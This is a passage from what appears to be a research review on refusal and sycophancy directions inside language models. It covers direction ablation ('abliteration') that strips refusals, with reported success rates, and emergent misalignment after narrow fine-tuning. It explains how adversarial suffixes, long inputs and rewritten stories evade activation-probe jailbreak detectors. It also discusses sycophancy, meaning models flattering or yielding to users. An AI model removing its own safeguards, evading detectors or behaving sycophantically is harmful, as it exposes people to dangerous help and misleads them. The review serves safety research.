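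They next tested how much of the behaviour depended on the response direction. They ran the model on the same text under both instructions, giving activations x⁺ with the sycophantic instruction and x⁻ with the normal one, and swapped only the score along the direction:

x′ = x⁺ + (r̂·x⁻ − r̂·x⁺)r̂

Swapping only the activation's score along the direction removed 30% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers. Swapping everything except that score removed 49%, and swapping the whole activation removed 81%. The direction therefore affected sycophancy, but much of the difference between the two instructions lay outside it.

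Disrupting the internal connections that build up the refusal score made the model strongly favour compliance. Restoring only the refusal score at one layer recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal, compared with 30% for sycophancy, which suggests that refusal is far simpler.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the two tests disrupted the model in different ways. In the refusal test, the disrupted connections carried the values they would have had with the refusal direction removed. Most of the damage was therefore along that direction, so restoring the score repaired it. The sycophancy test changed the instruction, which can alter many things at once. A closer equivalent for refusal would be to give harmful prompts the refusal scores of harmless ones. The affine edit does roughly this, and in Siu and colleagues' experiments it made Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers to 84% of harmful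 prompts. Refusal probably depends more on a single score than sycophancy does, but the difference may be smaller than the gap between 94% and 30%.

One reason may be that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, steering along each direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. In four other models, after the directions for one behaviour were removed, a classifier could barely detect that behaviour but could still detect the other two. This is good evidence that the signals are distinct, but it doesn't show that the models stopped behaving that way.

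Truthfulness is partly separate from sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-3 towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but hardly reduced how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Steering against sycophancy did reduce this, with little effect on accuracy.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction for controlling whether a model gives in to a user's objections. It describes earlier work in which sycophancy could be read from the residual stream but steered only through a few attention heads. It also cites an experiment in which directions for doubt and scrutiny achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a dedicated vector did, despite being largely independent of that vector. As with personas and refusal, a vector named after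 one trait can have a large effect on another.

Sycophancy and lying may share a mechanism in many models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that in 12 open-weight models from five developers, sycophancy about facts and lying relied on the same small set of attention heads within each model. Projection ablation was one of three methods that supported this finding. Because the finding concerns attention heads, it doesn't imply that one direction in the residual stream would control sycophancy in all 12 models.

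### Character traits and broad misalignment

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applied the persona-vector method to 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares steering the model with giving the same model a written instruction.

| Behaviour | Steering | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
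| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but steered answers averaged only 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance across all trials, compared with at least about 88 and 79 for written instructions. An answer could therefore score highly for a trait such as extraversion while ignoring the question.

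Bas and Novak expected a vector to work better if its positive and negative examples differed more. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.05, so the size of this difference did not help predict how well a vector would work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aim. Bas and Novak did not ablate any of their vectors, so it isn't clear whether the model needs those directions to show the traits without steering.

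Some evidence about removal comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the models sometimes praised dictators in unrelated conversations.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model process identical answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations should mostly reflect the speaker's description. This gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code, and the sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

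That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space barely overlap. Directions for writing style overlapped even more between subjects. The interventions are stronger evidence. When the persona directions were added to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were broadly misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. When Nadaf removed the directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but removing the same number of random directions changed nothing.

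However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. A model that never learns to give bad advice in one area has nothing to generalise, so the experiment can't show that these directions are responsible only for the spread. Removing the directions after training was less successful. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights, and the misaligned tendency survived all of them. In the clearest case, the model had rebuilt about 97% of the signal within the directions the edit was meant to clear. This failure is notable because permanent edits often work for refusal, but it comes from a single model.

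### Is refusal unusually easy to control?

Refusal is nearly a yes-or-no choice, and an ordinary chat model often makes it in the first few words. An intervention at that point could determine the whole answer, which would explain why one direction has so much influence. The results from LLaDA fit this explanation, since removing the refusal direction in the early rounds of generation produced most of the effect.

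But other choices between two options that a model makes early in its answer have been much harder to steer. Tan and colleagues used questions that a model could answer with a single letter or word, and their vectors still pushed many answers the wrong way. Wang and colleagues couldn't reliably suppress refusals prompted by an instruction, although these are as much a yes-or-no choice as refusals on safety grounds. Steering also had only a modest effect on refusals of questions that an image didn't contain enough evidence to answer. Bas and Novak found that steering was often worse than a written instruction at making a model write in capital letters, which is visible from the first word, but worked well for personality traits that develop over a whole answer.

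A two-way choice, such as refusing or complying, may instead make steering look more effective than it is. Suppose a model refuses when its score exceeds 3.9. If steering halves the score from 6.4 to 3.2, the model stops refusing. The same reduction in a trait that judges rate from 0 to 100 might only halve the rating. In the steering tests by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, refusals fell from 98% to 3% and the average sycophancy rating fell from 80 to 39. Those figures alone don't show that steering affected the refusal signal more than the sycophancy signal.

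Training better explains the remaining difference. Developers train models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests in similar words, and Labunets found that more varied openings made refusals harder to remove by ablating one direction. Few other behaviours are trained so uniformly. If this explanation is right, ablating one direction should remove sycophancy more easily from a model trained to agree with users in the same few words than from one trained to agree in many different ways.

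## Detecting jailbreaks from the refusal signal

A detector based on high projection scores could help against jailbreaks, because it may flag a harmful request even when the model answers it. But a jailbreak that works by lowering the refusal signal also lowers the projection score.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector can flag a harmless prompt, which is a false alarm, or miss a harmful one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 6.4, 5.0 and 3.0, and three harmless ones score 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4. A threshold of 3.9 catches two of the harmful prompts and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all three but also flags the harmless prompt that scored 3.5.

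The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one. Pairing each harmful prompt in this example with each harmless one gives nine pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in all but one, where it scores 3.0 and the harmless prompt scores 3.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless prompts usually score higher than harmful ones.

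A detector with a high AUROC can be impractical when harmful prompts are rare. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 95 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of its flags are wrong. A developer who wants to block prompts automatically needs a much lower false-alarm rate or a second check on flagged prompts.

### A suffix that hides the signal

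Arditi and colleagues ran an early test of this problem in their 2024 paper. They found one nonsense suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B, and took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request unchanged, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, then measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

Similarity to the refusal direction was high for the unchanged harmful requests and stayed high when random suffixes were added. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless prompts. A detector measuring this similarity at the same token would therefore have caught the original requests and missed the jailbroken ones, even though nobody had designed the suffix to fool a detector.

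Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the words of the request. With the adversarial suffix, they drew mostly on the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues note that this analysis covers one model and one suffix, so it shows that a jailbreak can hide the signal but not how often this happens.

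### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The result conflicts with Zou and colleagues' finding that their harmfulness direction still worked under a suffix attack on Vicuna. Arditi and colleagues note the contrast but do not resolve it.

One possible explanation is that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). A jailbreak could then suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues separated the two signals by token position.

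Token position matters a great deal for suffix attacks because the suffix comes after the request and, in a left-to-right model, cannot change any activation on the request itself. If the last word of the request carries a harmfulness signal, that signal is the same with and without the suffix. The suffix can only stop later tokens from picking it up, which is consistent with the change that Arditi and colleagues saw in the attention heads.

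This protection doesn't extend to jailbreaks that put a story or false context before the request, or that reword it, because these can change the activations on the request itself. A detector also cannot locate the boundary between the request and the suffix. It could score every token and use the highest score, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm.

Separate signals may not fully explain the conflict. Both teams computed their directions by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions, so the names they chose don't show that one direction measures harmfulness and the other refusal. They also used different models and suffixes. A direct test would compute directions at several token positions in one model and compare them on the same jailbreaks.

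### Hazardous questions with multiple-choice answers

The refusal signal can also be weak when nobody is attacking the model. Epifantsev and colleagues used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options to make an open-ended version of each question, then gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended questions and Qwen about 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form.

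The researchers computed a refusal direction from a separate set of prompts and measured its cosine similarity with the activations at layer 11 of Llama.

| Prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |
| WMDP questions it usually refuses, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |

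A detector with its threshold halfway between the harmful and harmless prompts, at about 0.19, would miss the multiple-choice questions. It would also miss most of the open-ended ones, although the model usually refuses them. In Qwen, the difference between formats was much smaller and noisier, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat it only as suggestive.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. For questions that Llama usually refused, adding that instruction cut the probability of a typical refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice had a much smaller effect.

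Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. This gives their argument some support, but most of the lost refusals did not return. The heads are also in roughly the last quarter of the network, so they can't have caused the low similarity at layer 11. The letter instruction must also affect the refusal signal earlier in the network.

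The comparison doesn't seem to include harmless multiple-choice questions, which would show whether the format lowers every score. If the format does, a separate threshold for multiple-choice questions might still catch the hazardous ones. D'Incà and colleagues dealt with a similar shift by subtracting the average effect of an image.

### Detectors for images and text

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector for vision-language models from a list of words instead of contrasting prompts. They started with words that the models often produced when given harmful images and requests, then added related words that scored highly at intermediate layers. The final list has 20 entries. A vector v has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary.

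At each layer, HiddenDetect takes the activation h at the last token of the prompt and multiplies it by U, the matrix that the model normally uses after its final layer to score possible next words. It then compares the result with the list:

F = cos(Uh, v)

Suppose the vocabulary were only "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "the", and the first two were on the list. If an activation gave them scores of 3, 1, 1 and 5, F would be (3 + 1) / (6 × √2), or about 0.47. The detector sums F over a range of middle and late layers, which the researchers chose by comparing six harmful prompts with six harmless ones.

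Although it is constructed differently, HiddenDetect still measures activations along a fixed direction. The numerator of its score is the dot product of h with the sum of the listed words' output vectors, so the word list determines that direction. It may not be purely a refusal direction, because the list contains "sorry" and "unfortunately" but also "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", which describe harm. The score could therefore stay high when the model is not inclined to refuse.

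Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM and Qwen-VL. On MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests paired with images, AUROC was 0.91 to 0.997. It fell to 0.76 to 0.85 on FigStep, an attack that displays harmful instructions as text in a picture. The harmless inputs in both tests came from MM-Vet, which contains ordinary questions about images. On XSTest, whose harmless text prompts sound dangerous, AUROC was 0.76 to 0.87.

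Several of the six harmful prompts used to choose the detector's layers closely resemble the attacks in the tests, so these attacks were not entirely new to the detector. The choice of layers had a large effect. In a separate comparison on the FigStep images, the AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers and 0.64 with all layers.

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (October 2025) tested HiddenDetect and a detector of their own on five other attacks. Their detector has a classifier at each layer that estimates how likely the input is to be unsafe. They trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of ordinary safe and unsafe inputs, none of which contained a jailbreak, so all five attacks were new to the detector. A separate network learned the pattern of scores that safe inputs produce across layers, and the detector flags inputs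 that deviate from this pattern.

Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs, the first using harmless inputs from SEED-Bench, a collection of questions about images, and the second using harmless inputs from MM-Vet2, a later version of MM-Vet. MML is an attack that encodes the harmful request across the image and the text and has the model decode it.

| Model | HiddenDetect, average of five attacks | HiddenDetect, MML only | Liang and colleagues, average of five attacks |
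|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.9999 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.58 | 0.9999 / 0.98 |
| CogVLM | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.9999 / 0.97 |

HiddenDetect did worse than chance on MML in LLaVA with either set of harmless inputs, and in Qwen2.5-VL with one of them. Changing only the harmless inputs raised its average AUROC by 0.14 in Qwen2.5-VL and lowered it by 0.12 in CogVLM. A jailbreak detector's AUROC therefore means little unless the researchers also say which harmless inputs they used.

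The new detector's near-perfect results may come from recognising the unusual format of the attacks rather than harm, because Liang and colleagues applied the attacks only to harmful requests. In LLaVA, the detector's scores for MML inputs varied about six to seventeen times less than its scores for the other four attacks, even though most of the attacks used the same harmful questions. That would make sense if the detector was responding mainly to MML's fixed format. Testing it on harmless requests in the same format would separate the two explanations, much as the random suffixes did for Arditi and colleagues.

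The same experiment also shows that a detector can have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold. Liang and colleagues set thresholds on a third collection of harmless inputs, aiming to flag about 10% of them. In LLaVA the threshold was 0.075, but harmless MM-Vet2 inputs averaged 0.107, and their average also exceeded the threshold in the other two models. The detector would probably have flagged many harmless questions, despite AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. This is a natural risk when a detector flags anything unlike its training data, because harmless inputs can be unfamiliar too.

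On average, the classifiers scored attacked inputs as less unsafe than plain harmful ones but more unsafe than harmless ones, especially in the middle layers. Attacks on these models therefore seem to weaken the signal without removing it, unlike the suffix attack on Qwen 1.8B.

### Trained probes are not refusal directions

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have all described activation-based detectors for their own models. None of these detectors uses a refusal direction. They are trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. The simplest kind is linear:

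p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is an activation, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b to reduce errors on labelled examples.

A linear probe also uses a direction, w, which can be better for detection than the difference in means. In the two-number model, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Suppose the second number typically varies by 10 between prompts for reasons unrelated to harm, while the first varies by only 0.5. Along the difference in means, the averages are 5 apart but individual scores vary by about 8, so the groups overlap heavily. If a probe learned to ignore the second number, the averages would be only 3 apart, but scores would vary by just 0.5 and the groups would hardly overlap.

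Developers can also label the training examples according to their own policy, so a probe can learn to flag requests that the model would answer. Training doesn't require the probe's direction to control refusal, and the one that Bosco and Srinivasan trained did not. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain information about harm, but it doesn't show that a refusal direction would have detected it.

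### Probes in production

Developers like probes mainly because they add little computation, since they reuse activations that the main model has already computed. A second language model that reads every conversation can be a good detector, but it adds a lot of computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation.

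Anthropic later combined both kinds of detector, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. A false alarm from the first probe only triggers another check, so it does much less harm than wrongly refusing a user.

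When Anthropic ran the system on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so at most one exchange in 2,000 was a false alarm. An earlier system flagged 0.38%. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent over 1,700 hours on this one. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how many attacks the probe would catch by itself.

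### Long and unfamiliar inputs

The most detailed tests of individual probes come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts, since including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

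| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

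An averaging probe can miss a few harmful tokens in a long input. If 100 harmful tokens score 6.4 and 900,000 harmless ones score 1.4, the average is about 1.4006, which no practical threshold could distinguish from 1.4. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but in a very long input the small weights on harmless tokens can still add up to more than the weight on the harmful ones.

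Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, an input of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of a false alarm. In the Gemini tests, the linear probe that used the highest moving average flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This solved most of the problem with length, but not the problem of unfamiliar wording. The last column of the table shows results for harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed about half as many.

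Kramár and colleagues also tried sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination sent on about 8% of inputs and had a lower overall error than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error overlapped. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

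In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. Their probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and updates its score at every token. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from long sessions in which models used software tools. They set a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set and kept it fixed for the other tests.

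On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because the same automatic judge labelled both its training data and the test data. The scoring excluded passages on which the judge gave no clear verdict, so the figures provide little evidence about borderline cases.

False alarms varied widely between sources, even with the same threshold.

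| Source of sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and controls | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| SWE-chat, ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.6% |

The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of almost nine points, but the gap between 0.6% for ordinary coding and 6.9% for deployment data is far too large to be chance. A developer who tested only coding sessions would badly underestimate how often the probe interrupts other harmless work. Some SWE-chat sessions exceed a million tokens, so length alone does not make false alarms common. This probe and every other detector tested were worse at detecting harmful passages when more text came before them, though the longer sessions also differed in content.

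The probe raised an alarm in most harmful sessions, but usually only once the first harmful passage had begun. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, it raised its first alarm before that passage in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It never raised one in the other 168. A late alarm can still stop further help, but by then the model has already provided some or received a harmful request that the probe didn't flag.

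Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had carried out against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could optimise prompts against it might find more such attacks, as Bosco and Srinivasan's test on a transformer suggests.

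## Older and newer releases compared, and the limits of one model

Most of the experiments so far used models that their developers have since replaced. To find out whether the results will hold for the next release, a researcher has to edit an older and a newer model in the same way and compare them. The most direct test is *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, which Richard Young published in November 2026. Young used five pairs of releases to check what the developer of one editing method had reported, that removing a refusal direction works on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones.

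### Five pairs of releases

Each pair consists of two open-weight chat models from the same developer, released 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair is two small Qwen models.

Young edited each large model with three methods that remove one or more refusal directions, and each small model with four. Another method fits changes to the weights by optimisation, without using a direction. Every search had the same budget and the same limit on how much the edit could disturb the model's answers to harmless prompts. The table shows the share of 972 held-out harmful prompts that each model refused, as judged automatically by WildGuard. The third column averages the direction-based methods.

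| Pair (older → newer) | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | 6% → 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | 13% → 11% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | 5% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72% → 88% | 25% → 42% | 5% → 19% |

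After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. With the optimised edit, the range was wider, from 26 points below to 34 points above.

Some of the newer models also refused more to begin with. In the large Qwen pair, direction-based removal lowered refusals by about 45 points in the older model and 48 in the newer one, so the newer model ended up refusing more only because it had started higher. In the Mistral pair, the drops were 41 and 60 points. Only in the OLMo pair was the drop clearly smaller in the newer model, at 26 points compared with 62 in the older one. The number of refusals that remain matters most for misuse, but the size of the drop is a better measure of whether the refusal direction has become harder to remove.

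### How a smaller study would have gone wrong

Newer models appeared to resist direction-based removal in tests of the OLMo pair but not in tests of Mistral Small, so neither result alone supports a general conclusion about newer models.

The choice of method matters as much as the choice of pair. On Gemma-4-31B, removing the difference in means did not reduce refusals. The edited model refused 90.1% of the prompts, compared with 89.3% for the original. The optimised edit reduced the refusal rate to 0.6% and another direction-based method reduced it to 40.4%, so the failure of the first method does not show that the model's refusals cannot be removed.

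The test prompts could also have reversed a conclusion. Of the 972 prompts, 200 asked for malicious code and came from a collection that Young had compiled. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma refused 49.3 points more of these than the older one did. On the 772 prompts from public benchmarks it refused 6.8 points less. The overall increase of about 5 points is just the weighted average of the two:

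(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

It isn't clear why OLMo differs from the other pairs. Labunets's experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 suggests that more varied refusals might have made the direction harder to remove, but Young did not measure whether the newer OLMo's refusals are more varied. The two models in a pair may also differ in size, architecture, training data and whether they accept images, and any of these could affect how well an edit works. Young also turned reasoning off, so the comparison leaves out refusals that depend on a chain of thought.

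"Harder to remove" here means harder within a fixed search, which can make a model look much more resistant than it is. Young also tested eight edited versions of these models that other people had released. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the most effective of Young's own edits, and one version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%.

### How large a difference has to be

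The search for an edit involves chance, so two searches on the same model can choose different edits. To measure this, Young ran each of the ten searches on the small Qwen models twice. The second run changed the refusal rate of the edited model by a median of 9.4 points, and in one case by 25.2. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten changes, the standard deviation of a single run is

σ = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₀²) / (2 × 10)) ≈ 9.2 points

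The 2 is there because each change includes the noise of two runs.

Comparing an older model with a newer one also involves two runs, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points. Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard deviations, or about 26 points, so a smaller difference between two models could be noise.

Only five of the 16 comparisons of a single method on one of the larger pairs passed this test. One of the five, the 26.0-point drop for the optimised edit on Gemma, passed by a tenth of a point. Averaging over three direction-based methods reduces the noise to about 13/√3 ≈ 7.5 points, which lowers the threshold to about 15. The average increase of 37 points in OLMo is well above that threshold, but the increases of 11 points in the large Qwen pair and 5 in Gemma are below it.

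A study that edits each model only once can't detect this noise. Its error bars reflect only the choice of test prompts, and with 972 prompts they are narrow. In the small Qwen pair, the newer model refused 14.2 points more often than the older one after the first run of the optimised edit (95% interval 11.6 to 16.9), but the two refused equally often after the second run.

The noise estimate is rough, because ten repeated searches are compatible with a standard deviation from 6.4 to 16.1 points, which would put the threshold between about 18 and 46. The searches used only models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and nobody has checked whether larger models behave the same way. The noise could be smaller for models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing, and larger for those in between. If so, only one of the 16 comparisons, a 61-point increase in OLMo, is clearly larger than the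 noise.

### When the judges disagree

These refusal rates also depend on the judge. Young compared WildGuard's labels with those from a list of refusal phrases, using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

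For the unedited models, the phrase list labelled 82.8% of answers as refusals and WildGuard labelled 80.2%. Labels assigned at random at those rates would match on 0.828 × 0.802 + 0.172 × 0.198 ≈ 70% of answers. The two methods' labels matched on 92%, which gives a kappa of 0.73. For the edited models, chance agreement was 54% and actual agreement was 72%, so kappa fell to 0.39.

Over full answers, the phrase list gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, partly because edited models often answer and then add a warning. Applying the phrase list to only the first 100 tokens almost eliminated the average gap, but the two rates for a given model still differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. The choice of judge could therefore change how models rank even if the overall average stayed the same.

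In an earlier comparison, which Young cites, WildGuard agreed with human labels more closely than matching against a list of phrases did (kappa of 0.61 versus 0.37). But nobody has validated WildGuard on the answers of edited models, and no human checked the labels in this study. A second language-model judge agreed closely with WildGuard (kappa of 0.82), but two similar judges can make the same mistakes.

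The OLMo result particularly needed checking because OLMo's developer also made WildGuard and trained both OLMo models partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The second judge, from a different developer, put the increase in OLMo at 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the result does not seem to depend on this connection.

Young estimates that human labelling of 100 disputed answers for each pair would be enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points.

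An answer that isn't a refusal can still be safe or useless. In the four larger pairs, another classifier rated 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

### Which harmless prompts to subtract

A failed edit may also be due more to the prompts than to the model. Researchers often take the harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, so the difference in means may partly reflect a difference in topic, such as hacking versus cooking. Matching the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts should remove this difference and leave a purer refusal direction.

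In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects for each. On a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, directions computed from these matched sets never lowered refusals below 9 out of 10 test prompts. Directions computed with 400 general harmless prompts lowered them to 0 out of 10 at several layers.

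Ten prompts are enough to show a difference this large, but not to measure it precisely. If a model refuses none of the ten prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Petrov attributes the failure to matching, which cancels so much of the difference between the averages that the remaining vector is too short to have an effect. But ablation normally scales the vector to length one, so a short vector should remove as much as a long one that points the same way. If Petrov's software skipped that step, the failure isn't evidence about matched prompts.

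A short difference is also harder to estimate accurately. Suppose that, in the two-number model, the true difference is (3, 4) with general prompts and (0.3, 0.4) with matched ones. Suppose also that random variation between prompts adds an error of (0.4, −0.3) to both. The first estimate is then (3.4, 3.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the true direction. The second is (0.7, 0.1), with a similarity of only 0.71. A researcher who matches topics may therefore need many more prompts.

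Noise probably doesn't explain the whole failure either. Petrov also compared the directions with activation differences from 18 pairs of prompts. Each pair covered one topic, and the model refused one prompt and answered the other. On a measure based on cosine similarity, the directions from general prompts captured 69% of the refusal signal and one version of the matched directions captured 60%, which is a small gap given how much their effects differed.

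Topic matching sometimes works. Hadetskyi and colleagues contrasted cyberattack requests with harmless prompts on the same subjects, and their edits greatly reduced refusals in several models. Petrov's result shows that a reasonable choice of harmless prompts can make a susceptible model look resistant, but Petrov notes that this result may not extend to larger models or other architectures.

Researchers can also use matched prompts as controls without computing the direction from them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt refused for lack of knowledge, one refused for safety, and a control for each. The two controls resembled each other more than the two refused prompts did at every layer measured. Shared wording would have made both pairs more alike, so it can't alone explain the similarity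 between the two kinds of refusal.

### Formatting mistaken for training

A similar problem arises when researchers compare a chat model with the base model it came from. Chat models normally receive prompts in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, while base models receive plain text. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's then mixes the effects of safety training and the template.

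Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared activations in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 200 harmful prompts. The study counted how many perpendicular directions it took to capture 95% of the squared size of the changes between versions. Using the same template for both versions reduced the count by a factor of 3.9 in Llama (from about 46 to 12), 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that safety training spreads its changes over far more directions than it does.

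The template control did not recover the refusal direction, however. The strongest direction of change had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the usual difference in means, because training also changes activations on harmless prompts. Nakamura therefore subtracted the average change on harmless prompts as well:

change = (chat − base on a harmful prompt) − average of (chat − base on harmless prompts)

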